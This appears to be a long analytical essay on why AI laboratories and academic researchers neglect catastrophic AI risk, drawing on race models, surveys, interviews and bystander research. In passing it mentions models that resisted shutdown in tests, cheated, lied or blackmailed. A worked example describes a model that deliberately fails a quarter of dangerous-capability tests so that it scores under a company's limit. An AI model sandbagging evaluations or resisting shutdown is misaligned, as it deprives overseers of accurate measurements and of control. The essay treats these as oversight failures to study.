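Risk rises with the number of teams in every column of the table. Outside the table, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

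Surprisingly, the paper's model also shows that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. If it took more precautions, the runner-up could profitably undercut it. When μ, the maximum capability, is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader has less room for precautions when more teams compete.

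In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to the case where no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Laboratories now publish test scores and sell their models to one another's engineers, so they are much closer to the case where every team's capability is public. In that case, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead and how much it would mind losing. The result is about knowledge of capability, so it is not an argument against sharing methods for making AI safe.

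The model depends on several assumptions that real laboratories only partly meet. In the model, coming second earns a team nothing extra, though in practice several AI companies earn billions at once. The teams choose once and can't make agreements, inspect one another or wait for regulators. Safety precautions also always slow a team down. If precautions sometimes helped a company win, it would take them without any agreement.

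### When safety is good business

Some safety precautions also help companies commercially. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, began as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more helpful, which is partly why companies adopted it. Customers in medicine or transport won't buy a system that behaves unpredictably. Unreliability can also hurt a company, as Microsoft learned when an early version of its Bing chatbot threatened users.

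Regulation gives companies another reason to work on safety, since the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models. But Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may want to design those evaluations themselves, partly so that they are easy to pass. The prospect of a lawsuit also encourages care, but it can discourage safety research, because a company that has studied how its own product might deceive people may look more negligent in court than one that never checked.

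Amodei puts particular weight on recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says a rival that hears the same reason five times gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing. This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and a company can satisfy recruits by copying the visible part of a practice. This pressure also depends on safety-minded people continuing to think well of the company, and the ones Nolan quotes no longer do.

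Customers can also pressure companies to be less cautious. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

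### Which kinds of safety work pay for themselves

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 and judged what commercial reason a company would have for each kind of work.

| Kind of safety work | Papers | Commercial reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes products more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: may help design better models and attract staff |
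| Robustness (behaving well in unfamiliar situations) | 10 | Strong: opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Fairly strong: helps satisfy regulators and reassure the public |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak: may make systems less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong: fewer false answers |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Weak: slow and speculative |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Moderate: helps with privacy law and safety rules |
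| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Weak: may alarm the public and invite regulation |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful, but hard to know whom to blame for failures |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak: little benefit except allowing riskier models into use |

More than half of the 80 papers are in the three rows with a strong commercial reason, including 31 in a single row. But the match between commercial incentives and the number of papers is far from perfect. Honesty research would be valuable to any company, yet there are only three papers on it, perhaps because some of the methods were still very theoretical or because companies keep useful results to themselves. Interpretability has the second most papers, although its commercial benefit is only indirect. Anthropic wrote most of them, and the study suggests that the company's values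 and history may explain this better than commercial incentives.

The counts are also rough. The first version of the study missed some relevant papers because of a mistake in the code. Arthur Conmy checked the area he knew and judged the data fairly noisy in a comment under Stein-Perlman (2024), *IAPS*, a forum post about the study. Even accurate counts would be a poor measure of effort, since companies may not publish robustness work that would help attackers. The commercial reasons in the table are the researchers' own judgments.

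They expected companies to keep neglecting research on models built to misbehave, safety among interacting systems, and designs that are safe from the start, unless governments, charities or universities paid for it. They thought work on power-seeking would grow once AI systems began to seek power in ways that caused trouble.

Anthropic's work on blackmail fits that last forecast, because the blackmail was a visible fault in a product the company wanted to sell. Solving Leike's hard problem, aligning systems whose work people can no longer check, doesn't yet bring the same commercial reward, because customers can't complain about a fault that nobody can detect.

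## How do the boundaries of a discipline keep risk out of view?

Many AI researchers work at universities and own no shares in a frontier laboratory, so money explains less of what they do. They still want their papers accepted, and for that they have to meet their field's standards for a worthwhile problem, good evidence and success. A researcher can meet those standards for years without asking what harm the work might do.

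### What counts as a result in machine learning

Most modern AI comes from machine learning, in which a system learns from data. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. For example, someone releases a collection of labelled photographs, and researchers can publish a new method if it labels more of them correctly than the last one did. The advantages are that anyone can check the claim and a student with a good idea can beat a famous professor. But the score measures only performance on the test, so it doesn't change if a government later uses the method to track protesters.

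*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri et al., 2021) examined what the field valued, using the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended up with 59.

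Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and only 4% argued rigorously for a link between the work and such a need. One paper mentioned possible harm and one discussed it. The other 98 contained nothing about it, including some on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in pictures.

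Birhane and colleagues also noticed that authors used general words such as "success", "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy. By that usage, a change that makes a system easier to control but slightly less accurate counts as a step backwards. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), the habit reinforces itself because the emphasis on performance influences which projects other researchers take up next.

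The 98% figure makes these authors look more negligent than they were. One paper offered a faster way to project a vector, a routine step in many calculations, and it is hard to say whom that could hurt. Conference papers are also short, and the most cited ones are not a random sample. The count stops in 2019, so it describes the habits the field brought into the present period, not its current behavior. It also cannot fully separate those habits from commercial pressure, since the share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% to 55% over the decade.

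### What happened when a conference asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both positive and negative outcomes. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use, among other things. Authors opted out in about 10% of papers overall, with a rate of 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers.

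About 80% of the statements contained a synonym for "negative", whereas only 2% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harm. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of papers differ and a statement can contain such a word without discussing harm. Still, it suggests that most authors could think of a drawback when asked, and that they had left harm out earlier mainly because papers did not normally include it.

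Researchers mostly wrote about familiar concerns in their broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts the impacts described in 300 of the statements into eleven kinds. Bias came up in 24% of them, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Loss of human control was not one of the eleven kinds. The most common, at 30%, was efficiency, which researchers often treated as a technical virtue without saying what it would do for anyone, although the conference had asked about effects on society.

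In 9% of the statements, authors indicated that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. Others said their method only improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to make new kinds of misuse possible. Each claim may be true, but AI has become powerful largely through thousands of modest improvements. If every author may discount the effects of a modest improvement, nobody has to consider the combined effects.

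NeurIPS gave authors little reason to put more effort into their impact statements. It said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. In a small survey cited by Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with more results.

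Ashurst and colleagues found some thoughtful impact statements, and they think one year with little guidance was too short a trial. A longer trial might have produced better statements, but it is less clear that it would have changed which projects researchers chose, because they can write a statement after finishing the research.

### What counts as evidence

David Krueger, an AI researcher, knew the arguments about extinction before 2012, but assumed that people in the field must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded in *Facing AI extinction* that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and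 their worries as science fiction.

This is Krueger's account alone, and he is worried about the risk himself. But it fits the earlier history, in which experts largely stopped discussing human-level machines after about 1973. Outsiders had little say even before that, since only one of the ten members of the 1972 Serbelloni group had no background in the field.

Krueger adds that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. That is awkward in a discipline that settles most questions by experiment. One respondent to Field's survey of AI experts complained that a passage about AI risk offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests that inaction in machine learning (ML) rests less on confident beliefs than on an unspoken assumption that things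 will go well unless overwhelming evidence shows otherwise.

Reviewers are right to demand strong evidence before they accept a claimed result, because otherwise conferences would fill up with speculation. But the same standard works badly for precautions, because there might be no conclusive evidence that a system can cause extinction until it has done so. Weaker evidence, such as a model resisting shutdown in a test, can justify precautions even if it doesn't prove that a catastrophe is coming.

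In an interview with Martin Ford, published as *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell* of Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that some AI researchers feel threatened by the thought of danger and look for a reason not to think about it. This explanation is less charitable than Krueger's, because it implies that researchers have pushed the arguments away rather than never properly encountered them.

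### Who knows the arguments?

Field's survey is one of the few that tested this. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. The others included about 100 doctoral students and the fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

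Respondents rated nine statements, based on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the results for eight of them:

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
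| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives to self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
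| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers should be treated with caution because they almost certainly come from just seven people. All of them are multiples of 1/7 (1.86 is 13/7 rounded, for example). The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests fourteen people.

Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would always work. People with the opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", tended to expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and to want technical researchers to be concerned about the risks. The first group preferred to build AGI sooner, but that preference doesn't show that they expected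 it soon.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people fell between them. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have thought both. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe that a danger is real and that others exaggerate it.

The survey also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. In this table, the "know a little" column is 100% minus the other two answers.

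| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount, or know it well | Academics who had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% | 80% |

The survey's abstract wrongly states that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true share is probably higher, because the remaining 63% includes both people who had never heard of it and people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

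Safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar than other respondents with some machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, which are models of how many connected quantities depend on one another. However, 41% of all respondents, not only safety researchers, had at most heard of that term. Not knowing a specialist term is therefore poor evidence that someone is incompetent or has never had the idea behind it.

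### Does knowing more make people worry more?

Survey respondents who knew less about AI safety were less concerned about it. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field takes this as a sign that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

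The link is weak, since a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The 15% is a share of roughly 25 people at most, or about four people.

Concern could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Safety researchers are an extreme case, since their job involves both knowing the terms and worrying about the risks. There were only eight to ten of them, but they could make up a third or more of the about 23 respondents who knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. Comparing academics only with other academics would be a fairer test.

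In an experiment, Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and rate the nine statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Russell on alignment, an older essay by Bill Joy that deals mostly with other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, included for comparison, was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the choice of text made no clear difference.

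This result is evidence against the hope that one good article will change a researcher's mind, but it is weaker evidence on whether ignorance causes complacency. The reading took under five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, so only a large effect would have shown up. Months of reading might still change researchers' views. A stronger test would offer a full course to a randomly chosen half of a group of interested researchers, then compare the two halves' views and choice of projects a year later.

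The evidence doesn't clearly favour either Krueger or Russell. The low familiarity supports Krueger, at least for the more specialised arguments. Russell can point to the third of respondents who thought an off switch would always work, although most people in the field were at least somewhat familiar with the alignment problem.

### Bridges that don't fall down

Russell thinks the field has defined its subject badly. In the interview with Ford he said that "a bridge that falls down is simply not a good bridge". Civil engineers treat staying up as part of what "bridge" means. Russell wants AI researchers to treat control the same way and count a system people cannot correct or switch off as bad AI, however well it scored. Safety would then be part of everyone's work and not a separate speciality.

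The psychologist Steven Pinker used the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2020 conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute, he quoted Russell's remark and argued that engineers therefore need no special warning. He said that car designers aim for speed but also fit brakes and a steering wheel. He did not worry about people giving an untested AI system one vague goal and control of the world's infrastructure, because he thought that would be so obviously stupid.

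Russell argued that the field should make control part of its definition of good AI, while Pinker assumed that it already had. Published research is evidence against Pinker, because if control had been part of the definition, more than two of the 100 most cited papers would probably have mentioned what might go wrong. The models that cheated or lied are also evidence against Pinker's trust in engineers, as they are against LeCun's.

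The comparison with bridges has limits, and Russell acknowledged one on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 40*. Bridges do not think or take part in democracy, he pointed out, as some AI systems may be starting to do. Engineers can also calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, but nobody can calculate as reliably whether an advanced AI system will stay under control. Changing the definition of good AI would give researchers a reason to look for a way to do this but would not provide one.

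### Conferences and teaching since then

By 2025, few of the researchers who answered Field's survey were openly hostile to safety work. Only 17% thought such work often wastes time, and industry staff disagreed most strongly. Nearly half knew the alignment problem at least fairly well. But safety-minded people may have been more willing to reply, and approving of safety work is much easier than publishing on it.

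Some safety research suits a field driven by benchmarks. Anthropic's automated audits, for instance, score models on misbehaviour, so developers can try to improve the score. Such scores make some of the risk part of a research result, but they may also draw researchers towards faults that are easy to measure.

Teaching seems to have changed less. Field took the survey's machine-learning terms from Stanford course materials but had to go to literature reviews for the safety terms. That was one researcher's choice, but it is consistent with a curriculum in which students learn machine-learning concepts in lectures and find safety concepts on their own. Russell told unSILOed Podcast that computer science students need to understand more than their technical discipline. He is well placed to change how they are taught, since more than 1,300 colleges and universities use the AI textbook he wrote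 with Peter Norvig.

Repeating Birhane and colleagues' count on the most cited papers of 2025 and 2026 would be the most direct check on the conferences. Software could reduce the work, and *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies it to abstracts from across computer science. But a count based only on abstracts would miss a warning in a paper's discussion section. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling on their own papers, it tended to pick up values that were easy to spot and miss subtler ones, so people would still have to read the papers.

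## How does risk become someone else's job?

Researchers who find the arguments about AI risk convincing may still not work on the problem because they assume it is someone else's job. Sometimes they are right, and relying on a specialist is sensible. In other cases nobody has taken the job, or the person who has it lacks the means to do it.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came through recommendations. About two thirds of the 97 worked at universities, and doctoral students were the largest group.

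Three quarters of the 97 researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, which Gates described loosely as AI that might replace people in all current jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives. Of these 73 people, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later, while 28% gave a very wide range. (Some gave more than one answer.) Only about 23 of the 97 therefore expected AGI within 50 years, and the published results don't include how many expected it within ten. The interviews are weak evidence about people with short timelines, but they record in unusual detail how researchers explain not working on AI's risks.

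Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. One, from misalignment, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended. The other, from instrumental convergence, was that these systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. To illustrate the second, Gates imagined an AI chief executive that gets a human to approve its plans by leaving awkward facts out of a one-page memo.

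People were split on both arguments. Fifty-five called the first argument valid at some point and 40 never did. For the second, the figures were 55 and 36. Fifty-eight people called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 called it both valid and invalid in a single conversation.

Some of the objections already depended on other people doing the work to make AI safe. Researchers said that someone would test AI systems and fix them before release, that people or other AI systems would supervise them, or that alignment would be solved in the normal course of development.

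Gates also asked many of them whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 who responded, 51 gave answers clear enough to classify. Three already worked on alignment, 13 were interested but had reservations, and 35 said no or worked only on nearer-term safety problems. Most of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said it was not their problem, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, and others felt too far from the forefront of the research to be a good fit.

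Accepting the first argument made almost no difference to these answers. Of the 37 people who had called it valid and also answered the question about work, 25 said no (68%), as did 9 of the 13 who had not called it valid (69%). The second group is small and probably unrepresentative, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Still, 25 researchers had granted that there was a dangerous problem and did not want to work on it.

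Many interviewees also thought that "other people are on top of this". They expected society, leading AI companies or governments to have rules and safety measures, now or in the future, that would stop things from getting out of control. The published results don't include a count of these interviewees. A researcher could check whether other people are on top of it, whereas "it's not my problem" is a judgment about the researcher's own skills and duties, which an outsider can't easily contradict.

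About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take a new action at work. None of the 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. These are high figures for one conversation, especially since the short texts in Field's experiment had hardly any effect. But the interviewees were reporting on themselves to their interviewer, there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could mean greater doubt about the arguments.

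Gates and a colleague who analysed the interviews gave further caveats. Gates did not ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one to avoid annoying a sceptical interviewee. One person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, and nobody checked all of it. In a forum post, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that being friendly and having a Stanford position had probably helped, and that most of the conference authors had not thought much about the world 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment. Many of the people who declined to work on the problem had therefore first heard of it less than an hour earlier, so they were hardly neglecting it.

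### Diffusion of responsibility

People who care about a problem may still do less about it when others could also act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on it, conducted with students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and discussed the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Students who believed others were also listening could not tell what those listeners were doing about it.

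| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that someone in such a group reports it before it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column comes from applying a formula in the paper, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one person acts and n is the number of people present, assuming they act independently. By the end of the seizure, the victim was about as likely to have got help with five bystanders present as with one, although the help came later with five. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, but nobody in the largest groups had.

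A seizure victim needs only one person to raise the alarm, whereas safety research benefits from many people working on it. If each of five people has a 31% chance of acting, 1.6 of them will act on average. If each felt as responsible as a lone bystander, the average would be 4.3. Diffusion of responsibility can therefore remove most of the effort available for a shared problem, even when somebody nearly always does something.

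The students who failed to report the seizure were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided about helping. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected what they did, although the results show that it had. AI researchers may be equally unaware of what keeps them from working on alignment, so the reasons they gave Gates may not be the real ones.

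Darley and Latané also told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five reported the seizure. The group is too small to be conclusive, but the result doesn't support the idea that people hold back because an expert is present.

Later research mostly confirmed the basic effect. *Bystander Effect* (Barleben and O'Mahony) describes a 1981 review in which people on their own helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53% in groups. The paper also reports doubts about the story that inspired the research, in which neighbours heard Kitty Genovese being murdered in New York and did nothing.

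The bystander effect is weaker in some real emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an analysis of many studies which found that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, and that company can even make people more likely to step in. According to *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, security cameras in three countries showed bystanders intervening in just over 90% of cases of public aggression. That figure is the share of incidents in which at least one bystander intervened, so it could be high even if each bystander was reluctant. AI may be dangerous too, but there is no visible victim or attack in progress, and what a bystander should do is far less obvious. The findings about violence therefore offer little reassurance about AI.

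### Modular work

Engineers also have a professional reason to leave problems to others. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules, self-contained parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, at universities and in open-source projects. They found that dividing software this way also shaped what people felt responsible for. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their team.

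People who made general-purpose tools thought the responsibility lay with whoever used them. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. He didn't know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". Another engineer had used existing components to build a machine translation demo. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software because it was an open-source project, and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

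But people close to the users also passed responsibility on. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence customers said that program managers acted as a buffer between him and the users, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The toolmaker had a fair point, since nobody can foresee every use of a general tool, but that defence is weaker for someone who knows who the customers are.

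Employers often reinforced the habit. One participant said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Some teams gave their ethics paperwork to contractors. Another participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

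Modular work makes it easier to pass responsibility on, but people can still choose to take it, and some engineers did. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a system that finds faces into one that identifies people. Another kept a project to monitor garment workers at low priority until the client withdrew.

The harms in these interviews included bias, surveillance and military use, but not loss of control over AI. Widder and Nafus were also mainly interested in work outside the biggest companies, which build and release their own systems. A frontier laboratory that does the same has fewer outside firms to pass a problem to, but its departments can still pass it to one another.

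### Moral disengagement

Most people avoid actions they would condemn themselves for. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways they switch off that self-criticism and do harm without thinking badly of themselves. They may say that the cause is worthy, give the act a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They may assign responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They may play down the damage, see the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened.

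Several answers in Widder and Nafus's interviews fit this list. The client who wanted to monitor garment workers, some of whom were filmed working from six in the morning until nine at night, called the project "object tracking". A researcher with a new method for improving AI models said it was no more open to abuse than machine learning in general.

A statement can fit the list without being disengagement, however, because disengagement requires some self-criticism to switch off. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts, not making excuses. He had begun by apologising that his simple project offered little to help research on ethics. One way to tell a sincere belief from an excuse is to see how the person responds when it proves false. If the engineer had honestly relied on the client to check for bias, he should want to act when he learned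 that it never did, while someone using the client as an excuse would be more likely to find another excuse.

Engineers can also find the harm harder to ignore when they step out of their professional role. One participant found it difficult when people outside work asked whether his job involved killing people with drones. He worked on a general-purpose tool and wondered how far he was involved, but he couldn't deny that armed forces had used AI that way.

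### The problem of many hands

After a disaster, investigators may find that everyone did their own job and nobody was clearly responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government decisions to which many officials contribute. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and it still appears in recent work on AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how sharing responsibility among roles, teams and levels of management can leave no single person answerable for harm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

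The problem also affects what people do before anything goes wrong, because those who don't expect to answer for the result have less reason to ask awkward questions. Suppose that a company passes a new model through three teams:

1. The training team has to make the model capable, and succeeds. Its engineers notice that the model recognises about a quarter of test tasks as tests and deliberately fails them. They record this as an oddity and hand the model over.
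2. The evaluation team has to measure dangerous abilities against the company's limits. The limit for breaking into computer networks is success in 20% of attempts. The model succeeds in 18%, so the team reports that it is under the limit.
3. The product team has to launch on time. It reads the report, adds filters against misuse, checks that the servers can cope, and releases the model.

If the model also deliberately failed a quarter of the evaluation team's tests, the 18% is only three quarters of its real success rate. That rate is

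0.18 / 0.75 = 0.24

or 24%, which is over the limit. The training team knew about the deliberate failures and the evaluation team knew the score, but nobody had the job of putting the two together. This is a case of structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps a warning from the people who decide, although nobody hides it.

Sharing the notes would correct the figure, but it might not change the decision. Suppose all three teams had seen the 24%. The training team has moved on to the next model. The evaluators measure abilities and don't decide on releases. The product manager could delay the launch, but her bonus depends on the date, and she assumes the evaluators would have objected if the result were serious. The company never made anyone responsible for deciding whether to go ahead, so everyone can truthfully say they did their job.

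The same gap can exist between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only when one company's technology interacts with another's, so neither company's own checks would reveal it. Suppliers also keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons.

### Staff who are paid to worry

A company can try to close these gaps by hiring people to look out for harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done such work at technology companies. The interviewees found their colleagues largely agreeable, but hiring specialists had made it easier for everyone else to stop thinking about harm. Some product teams saw the work as "somebody else's problem" and tried to give all of it to the ethics staff, who could not do it alone because they needed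 the product team's understanding of the model.

Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model and shortly before launching it, when changes were hardest to make. A director at one large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because launches went through reviews and issues "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics or responsible AI team at their own company.

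The ethics staff also lacked power. One former employee said sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Another, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a product, with no protection if he did. An intern had three bosses in three months because of constant reorganisations, and could not find out what earlier projects had tried.

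These interviews may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The bias could go either way, since people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, while those with the most to lose may have stayed silent. Much of the staff's work concerned fairness, and a company might take catastrophic risks more seriously than that.

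### When delegation works

Specialisation is still sensible. Widder and Nafus accept that having everyone do everything would be poor project management. Airline pilots can leave most engine checks to mechanics because the mechanics have the aircraft's records, the time and tools to inspect it, and the power to ground it. The people responsible for AI safety likewise need information, resources and the authority to stop work.

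The specialist needs information early enough to use it. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when teams consulted them at the design stage, because the staff's suggestions could still change the product. In the example of the three teams, the evaluators needed the training team's notes before they interpreted the score. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could prevent. By that standard, the training team would still be responsible for reporting the deliberate failures after handing the model over.

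Resources include money to replace a flawed dataset, people to run tests, and time in the schedule. Some ethics staff had no budget for such work and had to persuade product teams to pay for it.

Authority is perhaps the hardest of the three to get, because the company gives something up when it is used. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80% had made recommendations that their clients did not carry out. If the company can ignore an adviser, the decision stays with whoever wants to launch. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson proposed adding oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different people. The product manager would then still set the launch date, but someone else would decide whether the model was safe enough to release. An oversight body can also become one more place to send a problem, so it has to be clear that the body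 makes the decision and is accountable for it.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with a process of this kind. Teams had to assess a product's likely impact at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". Staff who described the process mostly liked it. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which would not fix a product by themselves but could alert expert reviewers to a problem.

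Unlike a company, a research field has no manager who can assign responsibility for risk. The researchers Gates interviewed were relying on society, companies and governments, which may never have agreed to do what the researchers expected. A researcher could spend an afternoon finding out who works on alignment, what they lack, and whether any of them can delay a release. If none of them could, the researcher would have much less reason to leave the risks to them.

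## What do studies of engineering disasters show about people who knew of a danger?

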